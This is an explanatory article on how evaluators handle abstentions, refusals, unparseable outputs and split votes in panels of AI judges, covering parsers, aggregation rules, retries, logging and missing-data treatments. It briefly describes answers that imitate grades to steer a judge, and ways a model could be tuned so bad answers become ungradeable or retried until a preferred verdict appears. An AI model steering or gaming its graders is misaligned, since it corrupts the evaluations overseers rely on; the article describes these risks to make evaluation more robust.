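# Abstentions, unparseable outputs and split votes in panels of AI judges

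## How a panel of judges reaches a verdict, and what can come back instead

A panel of AI judges is a group of language models that each assess the same piece of work, usually an answer written by another language model. An evaluator combines their verdicts into a single result. Evaluators use panels to compare models on benchmarks, and some software teams use them to decide whether a change can ship. When every judge returns a clear verdict, combining the verdicts is mostly counting. But sometimes a judge declines to decide, a program can't extract a verdict from a judge's output, or the votes produce no winner. The evaluator then needs a rule for handling the case, and that rule can change the reported result.

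### Why models grade models

Human raters can apply subtle criteria, but there are never enough of them. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU can score any number of answers, but they count the short word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text, and an open-ended question often has no single reference. A language model can follow grading instructions written in ordinary prose, including new ones when the task changes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes this case and reports that 1,000 judgments cost about $12 with GPT-6 and about 4 cents with a specialised judge that returns only a label and its probabilities. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) credits Zheng and colleagues with establishing the use of model judges at scale in 2023, and says these judges have since replaced human annotation across much of evaluation.

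At first evaluators mostly relied on one judge, typically GPT-4. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, thought this a poor choice. GPT-4 was expensive, and it seemed to favour its own relatives: it ranked another version of GPT-4 second among the models under test, where human votes had put that version fourth. Its grades also moved with the prompt. On one question-answering dataset its agreement with human annotators ran from 0.52 to 0.73 depending on how the researchers set up the prompt. (The measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two raters always agree.)

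Their alternative was a panel of three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On the same dataset the panel reached 0.76, against 0.63 for GPT-4 with the standard prompt, and it cost seven to eight times less to run. But GPT-4's best prompt closed most of that gap, and on another dataset Haiku alone agreed with the human annotators slightly more often than the panel did. Evaluators had long pooled human annotators' judgments to even out errors, and Ruosen Li and colleagues had proposed using several large models as judges in 2023. Verga and colleagues added evidence that a mixed panel of cheap models could do better than one expensive judge.

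All those models are now obsolete, but the design is still in use. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), for example, takes the majority verdict of GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Even judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so a panel provides less information than the same number of independent judges would.

### What the evaluator asks for

In pass/fail grading, the judge sees one answer and picks one of two labels. In scoring, it gives the answer a number, often from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers and names the better one or, if the instructions allow, declares a tie. The evaluator may supply a reference answer in any of these formats.

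The format of the judges' verdicts limits how an evaluator can combine them when they disagree. Scores of 2 and 4 average to 3, but a pass and a fail have no midpoint unless the evaluator adds a half mark. Verga and colleagues therefore used a vote when judges marked answers correct or incorrect, and an average when judges scored them from 1 to 5. They averaged the scores because three judges choosing among five values often produced no clear majority.

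### One item through the pipeline

Suppose an evaluator uses Inspect, the open-source evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), to check whether a model correctly named the capital of France. UK AISI's *Model Grading* documentation explains that the framework fills a template with the question, the model's answer, the grading criterion and instructions for the judge to finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. If the dataset lacks a criterion for the item, that field stays blank and the judge has no stated standard to apply. The answer may also contain text meant to steer the judge by imitating a grade or an instruction. Inspect's default templates put a random code on the markers around each field so that the judge can tell real markers from forged ones.

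The judge model receives the prompt and generates text, usually some reasoning followed by a grade. It can also fail to return a grade because the request times out, the provider's content filter blocks it, the model declines the task, or the text runs on without reaching one.

A parser then reads the verdict out of the judge's text. Inspect's default parser takes the last grade it finds, so that a grade quoted earlier from the answer does not count. Parsers differ widely in what they accept. The parser in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for testing judge models, rejects conflicting decisions, unfilled templates such as "A/B/Tie" and any output longer than 10,000 characters, and it never infers a verdict from free text. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, tries six patterns in turn, starting with a verdict in a formatted box. If the first five fail, it takes whichever of the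 words "correct" and "incorrect" occurs last in the text. It would therefore record "I cannot tell whether this is correct" as a vote for "correct". A parser can discard real verdicts if it is too strict or record false ones if it is too lenient, so whether an output counts as unparseable depends on the parser.

A verdict that the parser can read becomes a vote, sometimes after a conversion. Spring AI Community's *Voting Strategies*, the documentation of an open-source library for running juries of judges, describes a majority vote that treats any score of at least half the scale as a pass. Scores of 5 out of 10 and 10 out of 10 therefore count as the same vote.

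The aggregation rule then turns the votes into a panel verdict. Votes of pass, pass and fail give a pass by majority, 0.67 by the mean and a fail if a pass must be unanimous. The votes may also leave no winner, or the majority may outvote a judge that was right. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), three judges checked claims against evidence and could answer that the evidence conflicted. In almost half the cases where the panel wrongly took a side, two judges had outvoted a third that reported the conflict.

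Finally, a benchmark score combines the panel's verdicts on all the items, commonly as the share that passed. That share depends on which items are counted in the denominator. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives the example of a run with four items: a correct answer, an incorrect answer, an item on which the scoring code crashed and an item whose grade the parser could not read. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5 because it counts only the first two. Dividing by all four would give 0.25.

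### Six events that are easy to confuse

Six different things can happen in place of an ordinary vote and a clear winner.

| Event | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | The judge deliberately states that it will not or cannot choose between the verdicts | "The evidence supplied does not settle whether this is right." |
| Refusal to grade | The judge model or its provider declines the task itself | Asked to score an answer about poisons, the model returns an empty reply flagged as a refusal |
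| Unparseable output | The judge completes its text, but the parser finds no permitted verdict in it | The text ends "GRADE: mostly fine" |
| Technical failure | The request or the software breaks before a usable response arrives | The request times out |
| Declared tie | The judge finds two answers equally good | "Both answers are equally helpful. Tie." |
| Deadlock | No option wins under the counting rule | Two judges vote pass and two vote fail |

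A panel can deadlock even when every judge returns a clear verdict, because a deadlock arises from the votes taken together. The other events happen to a single judge. A declared tie is a verdict, and the panel can use it wherever the instructions permit ties. An abstention, a refusal, an unparseable output or a technical failure leaves the panel short of a vote, so each counts as a missing verdict.

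Evaluation logs often don't distinguish refusals from malformed outputs. Bellibatlu and colleagues sorted every call to a judge into verdicts, refusals and malformed outputs. When asked which of two medical passages better answered a query, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed outputs in 1,000 calls. A log with a single column for failures would show 417 apparent formatting errors, 249 of which were refusals. Providers also flag refusals under different names, so a program that recognises only one provider's flag will miss all refusals by other providers' models.

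Refusals can also disappear from the results. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, a 2026 report on a Brazilian-Portuguese language model, describes a benchmark in which the judge, Claude, refused to score two of the six safety questions regardless of the answer. The category average covered only the other four questions, and the results didn't show this until the report added a count of refusals.

Whether an abstention survives as an abstention depends on the labels that the evaluator allows. Sonnet answered "UNCLEAR" four times when the instructions asked for YES or NO, and Bellibatlu and colleagues counted those replies as malformed. Had the instructions offered that word as an option, the same replies would have been abstentions. Technical failures need their own column for a different reason. Li and colleagues separate failures inside the provider's system, responses that arrive but break the required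 format, and requests that fail in transit, so that nobody mistakes an outage for poor reasoning. (In their headline accuracy figures all of these still count as errors.)

A judge that declares a tie is claiming that neither answer is better, while a judge that abstains makes no such claim. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in model judges, records a model's tie as T and a human rater's abstention as a dash. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests preferences about advertising in model answers, combines the votes of eight judges by majority and records "Tie" whenever the leading options receive the same number of votes. A panel split four to four between answers A and B therefore gets the same entry as a panel whose eight judges all found the answers equal.

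A split vote is any vote that is not unanimous, and most split votes have a winner. Two passes and a fail, for example, is a pass under majority rule. If an odd number of judges all vote, they can deadlock, with no winner, when there are three options but not when there are two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges choosing among three labels finished 3–3–3 or 4–4–1 on 11 of 1,000 items in one dataset and on 4 of 1,000 in another. The counting rule also matters, because a 4–3–2 vote has a winner if the rule requires only the most votes, but not if it requires more than half.

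A missing verdict can cause a tie that the full panel would not have had. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* removed each of its three judges in turn, and each time the remaining two disagreed on at least 11.1% of verdicts.

### One item, five results

When three judges grade an answer, one may return pass, another may return fail, and the third may return text that the parser can't read. Available evaluation software handles this case in several incompatible ways.

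In the Spring AI Community's library, errors count as fails by default. If the library registers the unreadable text as an error, the vote is two to one against and the answer fails. The configuration labelled "optimistic" in the documentation ignores errors and counts ties as passes, so the vote is one to one and the answer passes.

Microsoft's *Grader* documentation describes a panel that drops any judge whose response is invalid. If that leaves one pass and one fail, the majority vote is tied, and the panel uses the mean instead. With a pass worth 1 and a fail worth 0, the answer scores 0.5.

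Inspect requires a grade to win votes from more than half of the original panel, including any judge whose output can't be read. In a panel of three, a grade therefore needs two votes. If one judge's output is unreadable and the other two disagree, neither grade has enough votes, so Inspect marks the item as unscored and leaves it out of the accuracy figure.

The built-in majority vote in MLflow, an open-source platform for managing machine-learning work, stops with an error instead of giving a verdict if any judge has returned no value. Someone then has to decide what to do with the item, and one sensible choice is to have a person read the answer. Li and colleagues automate a similar step by sending the item to a more capable judge whenever their inexpensive first judge returns an invalid output.

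There is a case for each of these rules, but the pass is the hardest to defend because it rests on one vote out of three. Counting the item as a fail makes sense if approval should require positive confirmation. The half point reflects an even vote, but the answer itself may be simply right or wrong. Excluding the item avoids scoring the model under test on a judge's failure, but it leaves a smaller and perhaps unrepresentative set of items. Human review can settle the verdict, but it brings back the expense that model judges were meant to avoid.

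The choice hardly matters for a single item, but it can change the pass rate of a whole benchmark. Suppose 10 of 100 items end this way and 60 of the other 90 pass. The reported pass rate is 70% if the ten count as passes, 60% if they count as fails, 65% if each gets half a point, and 66.7% if they are excluded. Human review could put it anywhere from 60% to 70%.

An evaluator choosing among these rules has to consider why no verdict came back and what decision the evaluation serves. Garbled text may mean only that the judge formats its replies badly. A refusal may reflect the subject of the question, an abstention may reflect a gap in the evidence, and a deadlock may mean that the grading instructions are vague. A team about to release software needs an answer on every item and may prefer to err towards rejection. A researcher comparing two models can often drop some items, as long as dropping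 them does not favour either model.

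## Unparseable outputs and whose failure they are

A parser may find no verdict because the judge made a mistake, because the model under test ignored the format it was asked for, or because the evaluator's own code searched the wrong part of the output. A benchmark that scores all these cases alike penalizes some models for mistakes they did not make.

### How a verdict becomes unreadable

In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 language models checked feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Each judge had to return JSON, a text format with named fields, repeating every piece of feedback with its line number and labeling it "valid" or "invalid". About 18,000 of 193,000 labels (9.7%) were missing or unusable. Some judges named a field "line_num" where the parser expected "line_number". Some invented a label, such as "partially valid". Others garbled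 the feedback, so the software could not match the verdict to the original piece.

Matching verdicts to items is even riskier when a judge grades many items in one reply. Bellibatlu and colleagues had one judge grade items in batches of fifty, and one reply was missing eight verdicts. Accepting it would have shifted later labels onto the wrong items without any error message, so they rejected the reply and resent the batch.

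A judge can also reach its output limit before it gives a verdict. Evaluators set this limit in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes. When *SLMJury* allowed its judges only 10 tokens, the parser relied mostly on the last three of its six patterns, including the loose keyword search. With 8,192 tokens, the parser mostly found the verdict in the formatted box.

Refusals and network faults can occur in the same run. Of the 1,140 requests sent to the four newer judges in *Cherry-pick Override* on one dataset, 21 failed in transit, 14 because the service was unavailable and 7 because of rate limits. One judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also returned a refusal with no text and a reply containing only the word "None".

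The worst parsing errors go undetected because the parser returns a verdict that the judge never gave. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a near miss. Its judge scored answers from 0 to 100, and one way of reading the scores used only the first token, assuming it would contain the full number. A check before scoring began showed that the judge wrote one digit at a time. Without that check, a coherence score of 85 would have been read as 8, and the study's minimum-coherence filter would have rejected every answer.

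### Incorrect or unscored

Suppose a task tells the model to put its answer after "ANSWER:". A model that never writes such a line has failed part of the task. If the model writes the line and the judge then replies "GRADE: mostly fine", the model has followed the instruction, and the judge's unparseable reply is not direct evidence about the answer.

UK AISI builds this distinction into Inspect. Inspect records an item as incorrect when its code looks for an answer in the model's output and finds none in the required format, but as unscored when a judge model returns no readable grade. UK AISI regards the judge as part of the measuring instrument, so a missing grade does not count as a wrong answer.

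| What happened | Inspect's reason code | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer breaks the required format | `invalid_response_format` | Counts as 0 |
| The model refuses to answer | `refusal` | Counts as 0 |
| The model returns nothing | `no_response` | Counts as 0 |
| The judge gives no usable verdict | `grader_failed` | Left out |
| The scorer fails to produce a result for another reason | `scoring_failed` | Left out |

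Inspect applies the rule for judges strictly. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the reference for the scoring code, an item goes unscored if the judge awards partial credit when the default instructions offered only "correct" and "incorrect". The parser does not fall back on a grade the judge mentioned earlier in its reasoning. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* distinguishes a missing verdict from an item the scorer was never meant to grade, such as an essay in a set that also contains coding tests. The essay gets no entry, so it is not counted as a failure.

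In a few places, the software marks the model down for failures the model didn't cause. Inspect's default conversion doesn't recognise the word "pass", so if a custom scorer returns it, the item becomes a zero. Inspect's mathematics scorer marks an answer incorrect if parsing it takes too long, and because the scorer measures elapsed time, an answer can time out because the computer is busy.

If the evaluator doesn't specify a judge, Inspect uses the model under test to grade its own answers. A model that follows formats poorly then gets a zero when it garbles an answer, but when it garbles a grade, the item is left out of its accuracy figure.

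### A readable answer in the wrong format

MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing* documents a hard case for the rule, from a benchmark in which models measure tumours, angles and distances in medical images. The original parser accepted an answer only between two specified tags. Across 18 models it rejected 23.0% of responses on tumours and lesions, 26.2% on angles and distances, and 6.6% on a detection task. The benchmark's maintainers then had a second language model look for an answer anywhere in each response. For Llama-3.2-11B on the tumour task, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. (A readable answer can still be wrong, so these figures are not accuracies.)

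Inspect's rule would mark all untagged answers incorrect. That is fair if the prompt specified the tags and the benchmark is meant to predict how the model will work in software that needs them, but misleading if readers take the score to measure how well the model reads scans. MedVision publishes the strict and recovered results side by side, which seems the best solution because the gap between them shows how much of the apparent failure was formatting.

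Sometimes the prompt doesn't specify the format the parser requires. Inspect's numeric matcher ignores currency signs but not percent signs, because 60% could mean 60 or 0.6. An answer of "60%" therefore fails against a target of 60 unless the evaluator lists both forms. If the question didn't ask for a bare number, the evaluator made the mistake, even though the log records it as the model's.

### An answer that makes the judge refuse

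Under Inspect's rule, a judge's refusal leaves the item unscored. This does little harm to a comparison of models if the judge refuses regardless of the answer, because every model loses the same questions. Claude refused in this way on two safety questions in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*.

But suppose the judge refuses only when an answer contains working instructions for making a poison. Leaving out those items excludes a model's most dangerous answers from its safety average, so the average rises as the model gets worse. The refusal still does not settle what score the answer should get, but it now depends on what the answer contains.

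The same thing can happen without any refusals. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) tested a system for answering questions about medicines in several modes. The judges' verdicts were unparseable 47% to 50% of the time in a mode that wrote prose containing many separate claims, and 30% to 35% of the time in a plainer mode. Which mode came out best depended on whether those verdicts were dropped or counted as failures.

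Marking a single item "unscored" is reasonable, but doing so by default across a whole comparison is risky. An evaluator should compare the rate of judge failures across the models under test. If the rates are close, leaving out the unscored items probably does little damage. If they differ, something about the answers is causing the failures, and another judge or a person should review those items.

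### Why the measured rates differ so much

Published failure rates range from under 0.1% to about half of all verdicts, partly because some judges have to write more than others. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine large models each returned a single short label, and the parser failed 28 times, 21 of them on Llama 4 Maverick. Jain and colleagues' judges had to copy text and fill in several fields, and their failure rate was about a hundred times higher.

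Smaller judges also fail more. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) collected scores from 13 open-weight judges with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. The average failure rate was 0.59% on the HelpSteer 2 dataset and 3.38% on HelpSteer 3. The smallest judge, Gemma-4B, failed on 33% of HelpSteer 3's multilingual prompts. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found a similar pattern in 52,500 judgments from seven models. Overall, 5.8% had no readable verdict, but the smallest model failed 23% of the time. Its outputs averaged 131 characters, while every other model averaged at least 738.

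Model size does not fully explain unreadable verdicts. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) that asked for verdicts in free text, about 24% of the verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large model, were unreadable. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), Gemini Flash returned malformed JSON on 153 of 735 comparisons in one part of the experiment. The other three judges never did, and an average over all four would have hidden this difference.

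A high rate of parsing failures can also make a judge look biased towards one answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that one judge, Claude Sonnet, appeared to choose the answer labelled A only 4.5% of the time when comparing two responses. They traced this to parsing, because 43% of the judge's outputs on that task were malformed.

Finally, studies differ in what they count as valid output. *PRIMEAPE* reports three measures of output validity for each judge, including the share of outputs that follow the required format exactly and the share of expected verdicts that the parser could recover in any format. If a judge adds a sentence of explanation where the instructions allow none, its output fails on the first measure but can pass on the second.

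*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) studied judges whose verdict the software reads from the first token alone. That token was a permitted verdict on 50.6% to 100% of pairs, depending on the judge and the format, and changing two characters in the answer format shifted the rate by 17 percentage points. Published rates are therefore a poor guide, and evaluators have to measure their own with the same judges, prompt and parser as in the real run.

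### Failures recorded as abstentions

Some pipelines never show a failure rate because they turn each failure into an ordinary label. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used a panel at Amazon to check product data. Each judge read a product's description and decided whether a stated attribute was CORRECT, INCORRECT or UNKNOWN. For example, if a laptop stand's listing gives no weight, UNKNOWN is the right verdict on a stated weight of 1.2 kg. Seven models with three prompts each gave 21 votes per product, and the majority decided.

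The pipeline also recorded UNKNOWN whenever a judge's response was unparseable or the request failed, so an UNKNOWN vote did not necessarily mean that the description lacked the information. Scarinci and colleagues defend this default as conservative, since it records a failure as an abstention instead of a substantive label. They have a point, because they most want to avoid confirming a value that the description does not support.

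Still, a failure that defaults to UNKNOWN counts as a vote and can change the result. Suppose ten judges vote CORRECT, eight vote UNKNOWN and three fail. CORRECT wins ten to eight if the failures are excluded, but UNKNOWN wins eleven to ten if the default is applied. Three failures at once are plausible, because each model supplies three of the votes and an outage at one model would remove all three.

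The default also distorts the judges' measured accuracy. UNKNOWN was the final reference label for 36.5% of the products, so a judge whose every request failed would still score 36.5%. For a judge that usually works, the default lowers measured accuracy, and Scarinci and colleagues acknowledge a slight reduction.

In an audit of 400 majority labels, an expert overturned 5.0% of the UNKNOWN labels, 2.2% of the CORRECT ones and none of the INCORRECT ones. Scarinci and colleagues suggest that judges sometimes use UNKNOWN as a hedge. Failed calls could also have contributed, but the paper doesn't report how many there were, and the 5.0% and 2.2% represent only eight and four products. The pipeline saved the full text of invalid responses, so giving failures a separate code would have taken almost no extra work.

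### Constraining the output

The most direct remedy is constrained decoding, which stops the judge from writing anything except a permitted verdict. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets this probability to zero for any token that would break the format and scales up the rest. If a judge puts 0.5 on "pass", 0.2 on "fail" and 0.3 on other words, the constraint raises "pass" to about 0.71 and "fail" to about 0.29.

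*Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the general result. Let P(Y*) be the model's probability of producing the right output Y*, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the share of probability that falls on permitted tokens at each step along the way. With the constraint, the probability becomes

P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Z is never greater than 1, so the constraint can't make the right output less likely if that output is permitted. If the evidence does not settle a question and the judge may write only "pass" or "fail", the constraint rules out the correct response.

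A valid format is also weak evidence that the verdict is good. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks and scored format and content separately. The constraint removed the format errors, but content errors remained. In the pass/fail example, the missing 0.3 might have been the start of a refusal or a request for more information, which the constrained vote hides. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* therefore treats constrained and parsed verdicts as different quantities whenever judges do not fully comply with the format, and recommends that evaluators state which they used.

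Even so, constraints are usually worth having. After its pilot, *Pinned and Still Unstable* restricted the verdict field to A, B or tie, and kept the text parser as a backup. An evaluator who restricts the verdict field should include an abstention label if abstaining is legitimate, and should measure how often the judge departs from the format without the constraint.

### Repairing the text

Code can often repair an unparseable reply. Jain and colleagues mapped synonyms such as "incorrect" to "invalid", accepted variant line numbers, and matched misquoted feedback to the original when the two were at least 85% similar. This cut missing labels from 9.7% to 3.5% and sharply reduced the largest error of the panel's majority vote. Code can safely map "incorrect" to "invalid", but not "partially valid" to either permitted label, because it would then be making a choice that the judge did not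 make.

A second language model can search free text for a verdict that fixed patterns miss. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) tested this on responses from models being evaluated on finding security flaws in code, but the method works the same way on a judge's reply. Where a response contained a verdict line, three extractor models agreed with it on a median of 96.8% to 99.9% of samples. About 5,200 responses had no such line, but the extractors almost always supplied a verdict anyway, and the share they called vulnerable ranged from 44% to 57% depending on the extractor.

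In one case the extractors overruled readable verdicts. A modified version of gpt-oss-20b wrote "vulnerable" for both members of 99% of pairs, and labelled both members correctly in only 0.6% of pairs. The extractors read its full analyses and graded them again instead of reporting the stated verdicts. Their labels matched the verdict line only about two thirds of the time, and raised the share of pairs with both members labelled correctly to between 16% and 18%.

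MedVision guards against this with a few rules. The extractor never sees the image or the correct answer. It must quote the passage where it found the answer, and ordinary code then checks that the passage appears in the response and reads the number from it. The extractor can't change an answer that the original parser had already found. If the response states no answer, MedVision records that. If the extractor itself fails, MedVision records the result as "undetermined", which happened on about 0.4% of responses.

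### When to try again

If a request fails because a server is overloaded, the evaluator can safely send it again. The fault had nothing to do with the verdict, so the second attempt is as likely to produce a pass as the first would have been. *Cherry-pick Override* allowed one retry after a transport error and none after an unwanted or unreadable verdict. All 21 retried requests succeeded. The two replies with no usable verdict stayed in the denominator.

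Retrying until a particular verdict appears makes that verdict more likely. Suppose a judge passes a weak answer 20% of the time. If the evaluator allows up to five attempts and stops at the first pass, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Setting the judge's temperature to zero, which makes the model choose its most likely token each time, does not fully prevent this. *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that verdicts still changed between identical runs.

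Retrying until the output is readable can bias the results because it discards every response that broke the format. If a judge passes an answer 30% of the time, fails it 30% of the time and otherwise writes "partly correct", retrying produces a pass half the time and a fail half the time, and the "partly correct" responses are lost. A single retry is defensible if the log keeps the first response. Timeouts can also bias the results, because long answers and long reasoning are more likely to cause them.

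Inspect does not automatically request a second verdict from a judge when the first is unreadable. Its optional retry after an error can rerun the whole item, including the model's answer, so the judge may grade a different answer from the one that existed when the error occurred.

### What to keep in the log

Most of these problems are fixable afterwards if the log holds four fields for every call to a judge.

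| Field | What to store | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | The complete reply, even if it is empty or cut off | Running a better parser without paying for new judgments |
| Parsed vote | A permitted verdict, or a blank if there was none | Telling a real UNKNOWN from a failed call |
| Reason code | Which component failed, and how | Comparing failure rates across judges and models |
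| Attempts | The number of requests and the cause of each retry | Checking that nobody retried for a preferred verdict |

Inspect's default reason codes aren't detailed enough. The `refusal` code refers to the model under test, while `grader_failed` covers both a judge that refuses and a judge that misspells a label. An evaluator can add custom codes to distinguish a judge's refusal, a cut-off reply and an invalid label. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* recommends reporting judges' refusals for each item, which requires recording them separately.

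The log should also record each attempt and each repeated run separately. If Inspect runs an item twice and gets one correct verdict and one unreadable one, its default averaging gives the item a score of 1.0. The summary then counts the item as scored, and the failure appears only in the records of the individual runs.

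## Missing verdicts: exclude, fail, substitute or bound

Even when a log records which verdicts are missing and why, the evaluator still has to report a pass rate for the incomplete set. Survey researchers face the same problem when people skip questions, and they have learned that the harm depends on why answers are missing as well as how many are. A server fault that removes 200 verdicts may do no harm, but the conclusion can change if 20 are missing because the judge would not grade the worst answers.

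### How the gaps arise

The standard classification of missing data comes from a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. The names of its three cases are unhelpful, because "missing at random" includes gaps with an obvious pattern, as long as the pattern depends only on things the evaluator can observe.

| Case | What the chance of a gap depends on | Example with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the item | An outage wipes out whichever requests were running |
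| Missing at random | Something visible, such as the answer's length | Long answers overrun the judge's limit, whatever their quality |
| Missing not at random | The unseen verdict itself, even among items that look alike | A judge refuses the dangerous answers that it would have failed |

Evaluators can rarely be sure that they are in the first case. In the pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, about 24% of one judge's verdicts were unreadable. Verdicts must have failed far more often on some items than on others, because most items kept at least nine of the ten verdicts requested. If every verdict had had the same independent 24% chance of failing, only about 27% of items would have kept that many. Yet the study found no identifiable group of prompts on which the failures concentrated.

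Length is a typical example of the second case. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the tool calls of AI agents, retried failed judgments twice and still had no verdict for about 3.3% of calls. It traces these gaps to the longest outputs of two models under test, GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.3-70B, which came close to the maximum length some judges could handle. Because length is visible, the evaluator can compare the missing items with judged items of similar length. Dropping the missing items changes the mix of answers used to score those two models.

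Even a small number of missing scores can follow a pattern. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) used several judges to score an AI dental hygiene coach on seven measures. One judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was missing only 54 of 8,400 scores, but 25 of those were for one measure, instruction following, and 19 of the 25 were for answers from another Qwen model. Rerunning the missing items left the same gaps. The study therefore warns that its results describe only the responses that every judge could score.

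The third case does the most harm, and the visible data can't rule it out because the evidence is in the missing verdicts. The direct check is to have a person or a different judge grade a random sample of the items that lack verdicts.

### What exclusion does to a pass rate

The simplest treatment is to leave the item out. To see what that does, let p be the true pass rate, meaning the share of items that would pass if no verdict went missing. Let a be the chance that a verdict goes missing when the item is a true pass, and b the chance when it is a true fail. The visible passes then make up p(1 − a) of all items, and the visible fails make up (1 − p)(1 − b). After exclusion, the reported pass rate is

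p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

Suppose the true pass rate, p, is 0.70, and the share of verdicts that are missing is a = 0.02 for true passes and b = 0.15 for true fails. Of every 1,000 items, 700 are true passes, and 686 of them keep their verdicts. Of the 300 true fails, 255 keep theirs. The reported pass rate is 686 out of 941, or 0.729. That is almost three percentage points too high, although only 5.9% of the verdicts are missing.

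Subtracting p from the formula gives the size of the error:

p(1 − p)(b − a) / coverage,

where coverage is the share of items that have a verdict, here 0.941. If a equals b, the error is zero however many verdicts are missing. If b is larger, exclusion flatters the model under test, because more of its failures drop out than its passes.

A reader therefore can't judge from coverage alone how far to trust the result. In the example, excluding the 59 missing verdicts would have given a pass rate of 74.4% if they had all belonged to true fails and 68.1% if they had all belonged to true passes, with the same coverage and true pass rate in both cases. Exclusion can also make two models with a true pass rate of 70% appear three points apart if only one of them writes bad answers that the judge can't or won't grade.

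### Four treatments and what they assume

An evaluator can also count the missing verdicts as fails, substitute some other value, or report the lowest and highest pass rates that the missing verdicts allow. With the same 1,000 items, the treatments give these results:

| Treatment | Assumption about the missing verdicts | Reported pass rate (true rate 70.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | They would pass as often as the others | 72.9% |
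| Count as fail | They would all fail | 68.6% |
| Substitute half a point | Half of them would pass | 71.6% |
| Worst-case bounds | None | 68.6% to 74.5% |

Counting missing verdicts as fails gives the closest estimate here, but only because most of them belonged to true fails. If we swap a and b, so that verdicts go missing more often for true passes, exclusion gives 66.9% and counting missing verdicts as fails gives 59.5%, which is more than ten points off.

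**Exclusion** is easy to defend when few verdicts are missing and the paper also reports the alternative. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, excluded 38 of 7,952 results that it could not score. It also reports that counting the unreadable replies as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score of 82.2% by 1.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5's score of 74.3% by 0.6 points. Readers can therefore see that the choice makes little difference to either score. These replies came from the models under test, so UK AISI's rule for Inspect would have counted them as incorrect.

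When judges or models are missing verdicts on different items, exclusion also leaves each with a different set of items. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recomputed each comparison on the items every judge had answered. They also give a second figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement, which is the harshest reading. Using only shared items makes the comparison fairer, but a judge that refuses often then removes many items from every other judge's results.

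**Counting as fail** keeps the denominator the same for every model. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, applies this rule to refusals, unreadable answers and software errors, partly so that a model can't raise its accuracy by declining difficult questions. This argument is good when the model under test caused the missing verdict, but weaker when the judge did, since most models can't predict what will confuse a judge. It is stronger again if developers train a model against the judge or can tune its answers to the benchmark, because under exclusion they could raise its score by making bad answers impossible to grade.

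An evaluator can count missing verdicts as zeros without storing them as zeros. *Benchy* (2026), a proposed common format for AI benchmarks, records a blank score and a status such as "invalid output" for each failed item, but counts the item as zero in the average. Anyone who prefers another treatment can recompute the result.

**Substitution** replaces each missing verdict with an estimate. Using the average of the visible scores gives the same pass rate as exclusion but makes the result look more certain, because the calculation treats the invented scores as data. A better method uses what the evaluator knows about each missing item. Suppose a judge grades all 50 short answers and passes 40, but grades only 25 of the 50 long answers and passes 10. Exclusion gives 50 passes out of 75, or 66.7%. The judge passed 40% of the long answers it graded, so a better estimate adds ten passes for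 the missing 25, for a total of 60 out of 100, or 60%. This works if the missing long answers are no better or worse than the graded ones.

Statisticians often use a more elaborate form of substitution called multiple imputation. They fill the gaps several times with plausible random values, analyse each completed dataset, and use the variation between results to estimate how much uncertainty the gaps add. *Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of the Causal Effect Under Outcome-Independent MNAR Confounding* (2024) compared this method with exclusion in simulations of a different problem, estimating a causal effect when data on a background factor are missing. Exclusion was unbiased only when the gaps were completely random, while multiple imputation also worked when the gaps depended on observed data. Both were biased when the gaps depended on the missing values themselves, and exclusion then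 got the direction of the effect wrong in 9.3% of cases.

**Worst-case bounds** avoid these assumptions by filling every gap first with a fail and then with a pass. The resulting range is as wide as the share of missing verdicts. For scores from 1 to 5, it is four times that share. The data needed are usually available. Inspect, for example, stores the number of scored and unscored items with each result, according to UK AISI's documentation. The evaluator must add any items on which the scoring code crashed, because Inspect records those separately.

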